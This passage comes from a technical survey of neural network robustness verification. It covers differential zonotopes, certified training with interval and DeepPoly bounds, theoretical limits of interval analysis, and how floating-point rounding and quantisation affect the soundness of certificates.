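x7 = x1 + 0.5x1² + 0.5x2² + 0.25 + 0.125e3 + 0.125e4.

The range is [-0.5, 2.5], compared with [-1, 3] for DeepZ. The upper bound is better than the triangle program's, even though the formula treats each ReLU separately and uses only its l and u. The barrier does not apply because a region between two curves need not be convex. But finding the exact range of a polynomial with many symbols is hard. Bounding each term separately is simpler, but gives the looser range [-1, 2.5] here.

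### Differential zonotopes

Some properties compare two computations, for example that a network's outputs hardly change when some of its weights are removed. Ordinary zonotopes handle such properties badly because the analysis of each network adds its own error symbols, and these do not cancel.

Suppose one network computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(0.9x), for x in [-1, 1]. DeepZ's forms are 0.25 + 0.5e1 + 0.25e2 and 0.225 + 0.45e1 + 0.225e3. The difference between these forms ranges over [-0.5, 0.55], while the true range is [0, 0.1]. The error terms 0.25e2 and 0.225e3 are nearly equal, but the analysis treats them as independent.

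Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, propose *differential zonotopes*, which track the difference directly. The analysis carries one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference Δ between corresponding neurons. If the networks have weights W1 and W2 and biases b1 and b2 in some layer, and y stands for the second network's neurons before it, the new difference is

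W1Δ + (W1 − W2)y + (b1 − b2).

The difference between two networks' values stays small if the networks have similar weights. For ReLUs, the difference between two outputs lies between 0 and the difference between their inputs. In the example, the inputs differ by 0.1x, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1, a fifth of the best bound possible from separate analyses.

One property the tool VeryDiff checks is whether two networks' outputs stay within a given distance of each other. In eight of nine comparisons with other verifiers, its median speedup on this property was above 10×, and in the ninth it was 4.5×. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, its median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300×.

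The method did not help prove that two networks always choose the same class. A bound on the difference between their outputs is little help in determining the chosen class when two classes are almost tied, and a large input region usually contains such ties. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a property that accounts for the classification's confidence. VeryDiff certified 327% more queries for this property than α,β-CROWN.

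Differential zonotopes can also compare two runs of the same network. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use them in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* to cover all pairs of nearby inputs instead of only the inputs near a single image. Both runs use the same weights, so W1 and W2 are equal and the affine rule becomes WΔ. Δ starts as the set of allowed input changes instead of 0.

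Any classifier that assigns more than one class within a connected input region gives some nearby inputs different classes, so it can't satisfy strict global robustness. An earlier definition required only that a small change never turn a high-confidence answer into a different one. Athavale and colleagues weaken this further by requiring two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network is confident about both. This suits systems in which a person reviews low-confidence answers.

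According to Athavale and colleagues, the previous state of the art for confidence-based global robustness handled networks with 15 ReLUs. Their tool, TwoSafe, handled a network with 500 ReLUs and another with six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. These networks are still small compared with those that local robustness verifiers can analyse, but a single proof covers every admissible input instead of one image and the inputs close to it.

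## Networks trained to be easy to certify

The analyses described so far try to prove properties of a network that has already been trained. Certified training instead searches for weights that make the network classify images correctly and also allow a chosen analysis to prove that it is robust.

### From a bound to a training loss

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the training images. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. If m1, m2, ... are the margins over the incorrect classes, the loss on one image is

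log(1 + exp(−m1) + exp(−m2) + ...).

The loss is close to 0 when all margins are large, and it grows when any margin falls. Certified training replaces each margin with the lower bound that the analysis computes over the input region. The resulting loss is at least as high as the loss on any image in the region, so reducing it also limits the worst-case loss.

The example network has a single margin. Intervals give it a lower bound of −1, and so a certified loss of 1.31. DeepZ gives a lower bound of 0.25 and a certified loss of 0.58. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of 1 and a certified loss of 0.31, which is the true worst-case loss.

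Each training step needs the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss changes with each weight. The analysis computes its bounds by adding, multiplying, dividing and comparing numbers that depend on the weights, so the software that differentiates an ordinary loss can also differentiate the bounds.

Suppose two hidden neurons both equal x, the output is 3 times the first minus 2 times the second, and x lies in [-r, r]. Interval analysis returns [-5r, 5r], although the output is x. With weights 1 and 0 instead of 3 and -2, the network computes the same function and interval analysis is exact. An ordinary loss is the same for both pairs, but the certified loss is lower for the second. Training on the certified loss therefore favours networks that do not rely on cancellations interval analysis cannot capture.

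Training against attacks searches the region for an image with a high loss and trains on that image. This gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training uses an upper bound. Networks trained against attacks resist them but remain hard to certify. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained an MNIST network this way at radius 0.3. It withstood their attack on 91% of the test images, but the best of five analyses certified only 11.9%. Certified training of the same architecture raised the certified share to between 69.8% and 86.8%, depending on the analysis.

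### DiffAI and interval bound propagation

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced DiffAI, short for differentiable abstract interpretation, in 2018. It trains networks with intervals, zonotopes, or a hybrid of the two that needs less computation than zonotopes. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes an instance of this hybrid called hBox, which treats affine layers as DeepZ does and unstable ReLUs as interval analysis does. The output of an unstable ReLU becomes [0, u] and keeps no correlation with its input. In the example network, hBox still cancels x10, which is enough to prove the property.

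Gowal and colleagues used intervals alone in the same year and called the method interval bound propagation, or IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, summarise its schedule. The loss is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss),

and κ falls from 1 to 0 while the radius grows to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data. The slow start stabilises training. Later work shortened it with better initial weights and extra penalties on wide intervals.

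### Tighter analysis, worse training

Several groups found that DeepZ and DeepPoly give a worse training loss than intervals, even though they certify far more on ordinary networks. Jovanović and colleagues compared five analyses on the same architectures, using each analysis both to train a network and to certify it afterwards. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The tightness score was measured on a separate, ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve that plots the share of certified images against the radius.

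| Analysis | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | out of memory |

Intervals are the loosest analysis, yet they come first in every column. Tighter analyses do not always rank lower, though. DeepPoly slightly beats DeepZ on the convolutional MNIST network, and CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% on a fully connected network for pictures of clothing, compared with 40.4% for intervals.

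When training with hBox gives worse results than training with intervals, the cause must lie in the search for weights. The hBox bounds are never looser than interval bounds, so hBox can certify any network that intervals can. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox. Their theorem does not cover DeepZ or DeepPoly, whose bounds can be looser than interval bounds on some networks.

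### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues propose that two properties matter besides tightness. One is continuity, which means that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the bounds. DeepPoly lacks it because its lower slope jumps between 0 and 1 when u passes −l.

Their example has one input x in [-1, 1], one weight w to train, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input lies in [w − 1, w + 1], and the true minimum of the output is always 1. When w ≤ 0, DeepPoly picks slope 0 and finds this minimum exactly. When w > 0, it picks slope 1, and the lower bound x + w + 1 has minimum w. The certified minimum therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0, and returns to 1 only at w = 1. The gradient is 0 to the left of the jump, so it doesn't indicate the drop. At w = 0.1 the gradient points towards a larger w, although reducing w by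 0.1 would restore the bound of 1.

In the example network, the same jump made DeepPoly's proof fail when the input region shrank slightly. A tiny change to the network can also cause this jump. Adding a bias of 0.001 to x3 lowers the bound on the margin from 1 to −0.999 and raises the certified loss from 0.31 to 1.31.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the output bounds from intervals and DeepZ are continuous functions of the weights. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l approaches 0 and approaches 0 as u approaches 0, so its rule for unstable ReLUs matches the rules for stable ones at both limits. hBox jumps when l reaches 0, because the ReLU's output changes from a value in [0, u] unrelated to the input to an exact copy of the input.

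DeepZ is continuous and still trains badly, which they attribute to the other property, *sensitivity*. They shift the first layer's weights by an amount t and study the output bounds as functions of t. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in t. In DeepZ and DeepPoly, both parts of the fraction u/(u − l) depend on t, and adding up many such fractions gives a ratio of polynomials of high degree. With M neurons per layer and B + 1 hidden layers, the degree can reach

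2 · 3^B · M^(B+1),

or 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent stops early. The formula is only an upper limit on the degree, so it shows how complicated the loss could become, not how complicated it is in a given network.

The evidence for continuity is more direct than the evidence for sensitivity, because Jovanović and colleagues varied continuity deliberately. They loosened interval analysis by widening every interval by 2 on each side before each ReLU, and training with it certified 73.4% of MNIST images. They also tried a variant that widens the intervals by less, but by an amount that jumps as the bounds move. With few jumps, this variant certified 78.3%, but as the jumps became more frequent, the result fell to 68.0%, then 24.9%, and finally a trivial 11.3%. The evidence for sensitivity comes largely from DeepZ,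 the only continuous but highly sensitive analysis in the main comparison.

Simple repairs did not help. Fixing the lower slope at 1 stops DeepPoly from switching between slopes but creates a new jump at u = 0, where the lower line changes from x to 0. Using the line x for negative inputs as well removes that jump but makes the bounds much looser. Both variants trained worse than DeepPoly, and none of the modifications tested beat intervals.

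### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues smooth the loss without changing the analysis. They add random Gaussian noise to the weights and minimise the average loss over the noisy copies. They prove that, for any loss that does not grow too fast, this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable. On a small network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a poor local minimum of DeepPoly's loss in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

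One of the two methods needs no gradients. It compares the loss at pairs of opposite random shifts of the weights and moves the weights towards the better shift in each pair. Trained this way, a small network did better with DeepPoly than with intervals in all four settings tested. On MNIST at radius 0.1, DeepPoly reached 91.5%, compared with 87.0% for intervals trained the same way and 91.2% for intervals trained with ordinary gradients. But on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, DeepPoly reached 22.2%, compared with 25.7% for intervals trained with ordinary gradients.

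The other method averages the gradients at two noisy copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.2% to 54.9%. Interval training reached 45.4%, and the best of the more recent interval-based methods reached 53.8%. On a wider version of the network, smoothed DeepPoly reached 59.3%, compared with 56.4% for that same interval-based method.

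The paradox is also not universal, since DeepPoly beat plain intervals by almost eight points on the five-layer network, even without smoothing. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, whereas Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the analysis used to train it, and at larger radii. The advantage of intervals looks strongest at large radii. Intervals also still need less computation, and DeepPoly needed too much to train the seven-layer network on which the field compares its results.

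Zonotopes are still used in training recurrent networks. In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) train with the intersection of two zonotopes, taking the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound for each neuron. For attacks that may change every element of a sequence, they report certified accuracy 15 to 68 percentage points higher than with other training methods.

### What intervals can certify in principle

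*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that, in a broad sense, there are networks that classify well and that intervals can certify, so training should not fail for lack of one. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ > 0. Then there is a single ReLU network whose interval bounds, for every box inside the set, contain [l + δ, u − δ] and lie within [l − δ, u + δ], where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on the box.

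This covers robustness. If f is a margin that is at least 1 on every input region of interest, choosing δ = 0.5 gives a network whose margin intervals on those regions have lower bounds of at least 0.5.

The proof cuts the range of f into slices of height δ/2 and builds one subnetwork per slice. Each subnetwork's interval output is exactly 0 if f stays well below the slice throughout the box, exactly 1 if f stays well above it, and within [0, 1] otherwise. Multiplying these outputs by δ/2 and adding them gives the bounds. Halving δ doubles the number of subnetworks, so the network may be large, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result from ReLU to a wider class of "squashable" activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

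Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove two results in the opposite direction:

- For any neural network that classifies just three points, some valid specification over those points is beyond what interval analysis of that network can prove.
- For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, on the order of 1/α in number and separated by distance 2, with robust radius α, such that intervals cannot prove robust classification of the set for any network with one hidden layer.

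The first result is consistent with the approximation theorem because Baader and colleagues build a network for a given task, while Mirman and colleagues start with a given network and find a specification that the analysis cannot prove. In the second result, the regions around the points do not overlap, so a continuous function can separate them. The approximation theorem then implies that some network with more layers classifies them in a way that intervals can certify.

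Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, drop the tolerance δ and study when the bounds can be exact for continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. Earlier work had shown that for some convex functions of this kind with one input, no ReLU network has exact interval bounds. Baader and colleagues prove that tighter relaxations allow exact bounds for a larger class of one-input functions, and can allow them for exponentially more networks that compute the same function.

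The absolute value, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), illustrates the difference. For x in [-1, 1], intervals give [0, 2], while the triangle program gives the exact range, [0, 1]. The triangle program is also exact on every other interval.

Baader and colleagues prove that no single-neuron relaxation, including the triangle relaxation, allows exact analysis of ReLU networks for the whole class of continuous piecewise linear functions of several inputs, even if the functions are convex and monotone. Some functions in this class, such as x + y, are easy, but the maximum of two numbers is harder. If the maximum is written as x + ReLU(y − x), with x and y in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5. This bound is 1.5 at (1, 1), although the maximum is never above 1.

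Certification is less strict than exactness because it requires only a positive lower bound on each margin. These theorems alone therefore do not explain the low certified accuracy of today's networks.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Current methods combine interval bounds with attacks. SABR (2023) finds an adversarial image in the region and computes interval bounds for a small box around it instead of the whole region. MTL-IBP (2024) adds the interval loss and the attack loss with adjustable weights. The training losses in both methods are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but the guarantee does not require them to be, because a verifier checks the trained network.

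*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which starts from a "teacher" network trained against attacks. AD-CERT then trains a second network of the same architecture to match the teacher's class probabilities, giving the second network attacked images and the teacher the originals, and adds the interval loss to this objective. CC-Dist, also from 2026, trains the second network to match the teacher's internal features instead. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves robustness.

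| Method | Standard, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255, nine points above plain interval training. At 8/255 it leads interval training by only half a point, and SortNet is clearly ahead of both. SortNet is not a ReLU network. Its architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a margin above 2ε on the original image is enough to prove robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which introduces CC-Dist, calls methods of this kind the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at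 8/255.

Certified training lowers standard accuracy considerably. The teachers reached 88.7% at 2/255 and 73.6% at 8/255, and AD-CERT scored 9.5 and 19.9 points lower. But training the teachers to resist attacks had already lowered their accuracy somewhat. Melis and colleagues also trained the same architecture to match a teacher's outputs on unmodified images only, and it reached 89.9%. AD-CERT scored about 11 points below that at 2/255 and 36 points below it at 8/255. The loss relative to ordinary training is probably at least as large, since matching a robust teacher is not the best way to maximise standard accuracy.

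Published figures may also be somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers commonly tune training settings on the test images. CTBench, the benchmark that supplied the IBP and MTL-IBP results above, did this too. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse. They also compared methods across the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, well-tuned interval training from 2018 was still among the best choices when standard accuracy is the priority, and they conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

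Tighter verification would do little to change this. At 8/255, a strong attack failed on 36.7% of the images for the AD-CERT network, and the verifier α,β-CROWN certified 35.8%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.9 percentage points. The attack failed on 42.0% of the images for the teacher, but α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

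## When a computed certificate can be trusted

A "proved" result applies to a deployed network only if three conditions hold. First, the abstract transformers must enclose every possible value over the real numbers. Second, the verifier must compute their bounds correctly despite rounding. Third, the deployed network must behave like the network the verifier analysed. The soundness proofs for the ReLU rules of DeepZ and DeepPoly establish only the first condition.

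### Checking the transformers

Designers of abstract domains usually prove their transformers sound by hand, and a mistake in such a proof can invalidate every certificate that relies on it. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language for writing a domain's rules and a procedure that checks them automatically. DeepPoly takes 13 lines in this language, compared with thousands of lines of C in the existing implementation.

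For each transformer, the procedure builds a logical formula. For ReLU, the formula is "if the input x satisfies its bounds, then the output max(0, x) satisfies the new bounds." The solver Z3 then looks for numbers that make the formula false. Suppose a designer forgets the chord's constant term and writes the upper bound as ux/(u − l). With l = −2, u = 2 and x = 1, this bound is 0.5 but the ReLU outputs 1, so Z3 can report these numbers as a counterexample.

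Back-substitution is harder to check because the number of rounds depends on the network. The designer therefore supplies an invariant, a statement that should hold after every round. For a lower bound, the invariant is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value. The procedure proves that the invariant holds at the start and that each round preserves it, so it holds after any number of rounds.

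*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) extends this work with a procedure called ProveSound. Directly encoding an arbitrary network with 10,000 neurons would require about 100 million possible connections, too many for a solver. ProveSound instead uses a *symbolic DNN*, a network with unknown weights and bounds that represents every part of a network to which a transformer can apply. Its developers report that ProveSound can prove existing and new transformers sound or detect bugs in them, and that its proofs cover networks with any number of layers and millions of weights per layer.

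Both procedures check the rules as written in ConstraintFlow, not the code of ERAN or of auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN. A programming error in that code could still produce a false certificate.

### How rounding can break a proof

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and the 64-bit format about sixteen. After each operation, the computer normally rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

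Suppose a computer keeps only three decimal digits, and we want to use it to prove that y = ReLU(x) is always less than 4 for x in [-3, 4]. This is false because y = 4 at x = 4, so the minimum of the margin 4 − y is exactly 0.

DeepPoly's upper bound for y is the chord (4/7)x + 12/7, which the computer rounds to 0.571x + 1.71. Substituting this for y gives a margin of at least 2.29 − 0.571x. At x = 4, 0.571x is 2.284, which rounds to 2.28, so the computed lower bound is 0.01 and the analysis certifies a false property. The error occurs because the rounded line reaches only 3.994 at x = 4, so it is no longer an upper bound.

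### Intervals as coefficients

To prevent such errors, Singh and colleagues replace each coefficient in DeepPoly's linear bounds with an interval that contains the exact coefficient. They use interval operations that Miné defined in 2004, which round every lower end down and every upper end up.

In the example, the slope becomes [0.571, 0.572] and the constant becomes [1.71, 1.72]. After substitution, the margin has a constant term of [2.28, 2.29] and an x coefficient of [-0.572, -0.571]. At x = 4, the largest product to subtract is 0.572 · 4 = 2.288, which rounds up to 2.29. The lower bound is then 2.28 − 2.29 = −0.01, and the verifier correctly returns "unknown".

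Interval coefficients complicate back-substitution, which chooses a neuron's lower or upper linear bound by the sign of its coefficient. The usual choice still works if the whole interval has one sign. If the interval contains both positive and negative numbers, DeepPoly multiplies it by the neuron's concrete bounds and adds the smallest possible product to the constant.

This can happen when two terms should cancel. The difference [0.571, 0.572] − [0.571, 0.572] is [−0.001, 0.001], although the exact coefficient is 0. If the neuron lies in [−3, 4], the smallest product of the coefficient and the neuron's value is −0.004, so the lower bound falls by 0.004. The analysis also loses the neuron's correlation with earlier layers, but this matters little when the coefficient is so small.

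Sigmoid and tanh need a further safeguard because, when l and u are close together, rounding can tilt the chord enough that it crosses the curve before u. Singh and colleagues report that this happens often for small input regions. DeepPoly detects these cases and uses the constants g(l) and g(u) as bounds instead.

DeepZ also widens its results to cover rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) traces this method to the same work by Miné. It also notes that DeepZ's intervals for a simple sum of constants are strictly wider than those from ordinary interval arithmetic.

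### Verifiers without this protection

ETH Zurich's documentation describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the linear and mixed-integer programming solver in RefineZono and RefinePoly. Such solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if it holds within a small tolerance, so a bound they return can be slightly too tight. RefineZono and RefinePoly, the ERAN modes that prove the most properties, therefore offer a weaker guarantee than plain DeepZ and DeepPoly.

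Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. They include α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum, five of the seven tools scored in VNN-COMP 2025. PyRAT, by contrast, rounds its intervals outward. Szász and colleagues, however, count the CROWN family among the methods that bound the real-valued network correctly despite rounding.

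Rounding matters most when the certified margin is close to 0. Branch and bound can stop as soon as a lower bound becomes positive, so that bound may be smaller than the rounding error in its calculation.

Exact fractions would avoid rounding in the verifier, but they can require far more computation. In Murray's comparison on a CIFAR-10 network, computing a quantity with exact fractions took tens of hours, while computing it in 64-bit arithmetic with tracked rounding errors took 19.5 seconds and gave almost the same result.

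### When the deployed network computes something else

Even a verifier that makes no errors can certify the wrong network if the deployed one uses different arithmetic. In floating point, the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant decimal digits, adding 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and then 100 gives 101. Starting with 100 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100.

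Outward rounding does not solve this. An interval analysis that adds the small numbers first never has to round, so it returns [101, 101]. This interval contains the exact sum but not 100, which a computer can produce by adding in the other order. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every fixed rounding mode of standard floating-point arithmetic if the deployed system may add in any order. They show that the problem also affects DeepZ and DeepPoly, which reduce to forms of interval analysis when the task is to add constants.

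The order of addition can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change between runs. Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on networks designed to behave differently under different arithmetic. All ten gave false certificates for networks whose behaviour changed with numerical precision and failed the hardest test of the order of addition. DeepZ, DeepPoly and their solver-based versions passed an easier test of order that the other six configurations failed. Szász and colleagues attribute these passes to luck, possibly because these analyses use wider intervals.

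Murray found false certificates from a verifier that computes a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a margin can change as the input moves. Its developers had formally verified the program, and it calculates in exact fractions with no rounding, but it assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

For three ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search at the standard radii found none for any test image. Murray then altered the weights so that the rounding errors grew greatly but the certificates stayed almost unchanged. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false, as were at least 7.9% of those for the altered CIFAR-10 network. Rounding may therefore be a minor concern for a network from a trusted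 source, but a certificate that ignores it gives no protection against someone who controls the weights.

### Including the network's rounding in the proof

One remedy is to model the deployed arithmetic exactly. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it follows that network's order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and these never change.

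Another way to account for rounding is to require a larger margin. If rounding can change the margin by at most δ anywhere in the input region, it is enough to prove that the margin in real arithmetic is above δ. The example network meets this condition, since DeepPoly proves a margin of at least 1 and rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes it by less than 0.00001. Measuring the rounding error on the original image is not enough to establish δ, because δ must hold for every input in the region.

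Finding a useful δ is hard for deep networks. *TAO* (2025) bounds the rounding error of individual operations, such as a matrix multiplication, so that results from different devices can be compared. It does not combine these bounds across a whole network, which it calls impractical for deep models.

Murray's verifier does combine them for fully connected networks, by adding a bound on rounding error to the Lipschitz method. The table compares it with GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly. Each percentage is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, with 62 classes in the ByClass version and 47 in the Balanced version.

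| Network | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit rounding | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.4% | 17.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 3.0% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| EMNIST ByClass | 74.5% | 52.1% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST Balanced | 54.5% | 0.7% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

GPUPoly loses most of its certificates on three of the five networks. Murray explains that DeepPoly allows for rounding in every product, and that these allowances add up as networks get deeper and wider. The 32-bit column still overstates how well GPUPoly does, because Murray's modified version omits some of the rounding. GPUPoly's own single-precision mode certified 90.5% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on the other networks.

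The comparison is limited because all five networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's verifier, while GPUPoly had the advantage of a smaller input region to cover. The results also depend heavily on the number format. Neither tool lost any certificates when rounding was taken into account in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic.

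### Quantised networks

Quantisation replaces a network's weights and neuron values with small integers so that it needs less memory and computation. With 8 bits per neuron, 6 of them for the fraction, a neuron can only take multiples of 1/64 between 0 and 255/64. Rounding to the nearest multiple can change a value by up to 1/128, far more than rounding in 32-bit arithmetic does. Values above 255/64 are replaced with 255/64.

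A certificate for the original network can apply to its quantised version if a verifier bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs. Suppose the original has a margin of at least 1, and quantisation changes each output by at most 0.3. The quantised network then has a margin of at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it gives the same answer.

QEBVerif, a verifier from 2023, computes such bounds on the difference. Its fast first stage uses intervals or, optionally, linear bounds similar to DeepPoly's. A slower second stage refines the result with integer programming. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use zonotopes instead. They analyse the original and quantised networks separately, then subtract one output zonotope from the other.

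Their new transformer covers rounding to an integer and cutting off values outside the allowed range in one step. If a neuron stays within the range, the rule is

y = x + 0.5·e_new,

because rounding moves a number by at most 0.5. For x in [0.2, 3.4], this gives y the range [-0.3, 3.9], although the real outputs are only 0, 1, 2 and 3. A version with constrained zonotopes adds y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 3. If x can leave the allowed range, the rule chooses the slope that gives the narrowest strip around the graph. Separate rules for rounding and cutting off would add two noise symbols per neuron instead of one.

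Debbas and colleagues tested ten small networks from ACAS Xu, a benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, quantised to 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the quantisation error, where smaller is better. A radius of r allows each input to change by up to r/256.

| r | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
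| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Constrained zonotopes gave the tightest bounds for the two smallest radii, and QEBVerif's linear bounds were tighter from r = 13. Plain zonotopes took 0.002 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 for constrained zonotopes and 0.56 for QEBVerif. All the regions surrounded the same test input, and QEBVerif's integer programming stage was not part of the comparison, so the crossover point may differ in other settings.

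At r = 19, changing the number of bits altered both zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, although more bits should reduce the quantisation error. The bounds at this radius therefore seem to reflect mainly the looseness of the two separate analyses. Debbas and colleagues did not use differential zonotopes, which are designed to avoid this looseness. Sharing the input's noise symbols between the two networks made almost no difference to the average width.

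Quantised networks also have an advantage for verification because integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions by scaled integers, as a possible way to get certificates that hold for the deployed network.

### What one certificate covers

A robustness certificate covers one input, one region around it and one property. Certifying 95% of a test set gives statistical evidence about similar images but does not guarantee anything about a new image. Retraining the network changes its weights, so the old certificates no longer apply.

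The shape of the certified region matters as much as its size. In Murray's comparison, the Lipschitz method covered a ball containing all changes to an MNIST image with a Euclidean length of up to 0.3. GPUPoly covered changes of up to 0.0107 per pixel, which form a box inside that ball. Changing a single pixel by 0.3 stays within the ball but is far outside the box. Neither region includes most rotations or shifts of the image, even those that look harmless to a person.

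A robustness certificate proves only that the network's answer stays the same, not that it is correct, because the correct class of a new image is usually unknown when the network is in use. In Murray's tests over real arithmetic, 46.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images received a certificate, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified. For about one image in ten, the verifier had therefore proved that the network would keep giving the same wrong answer.
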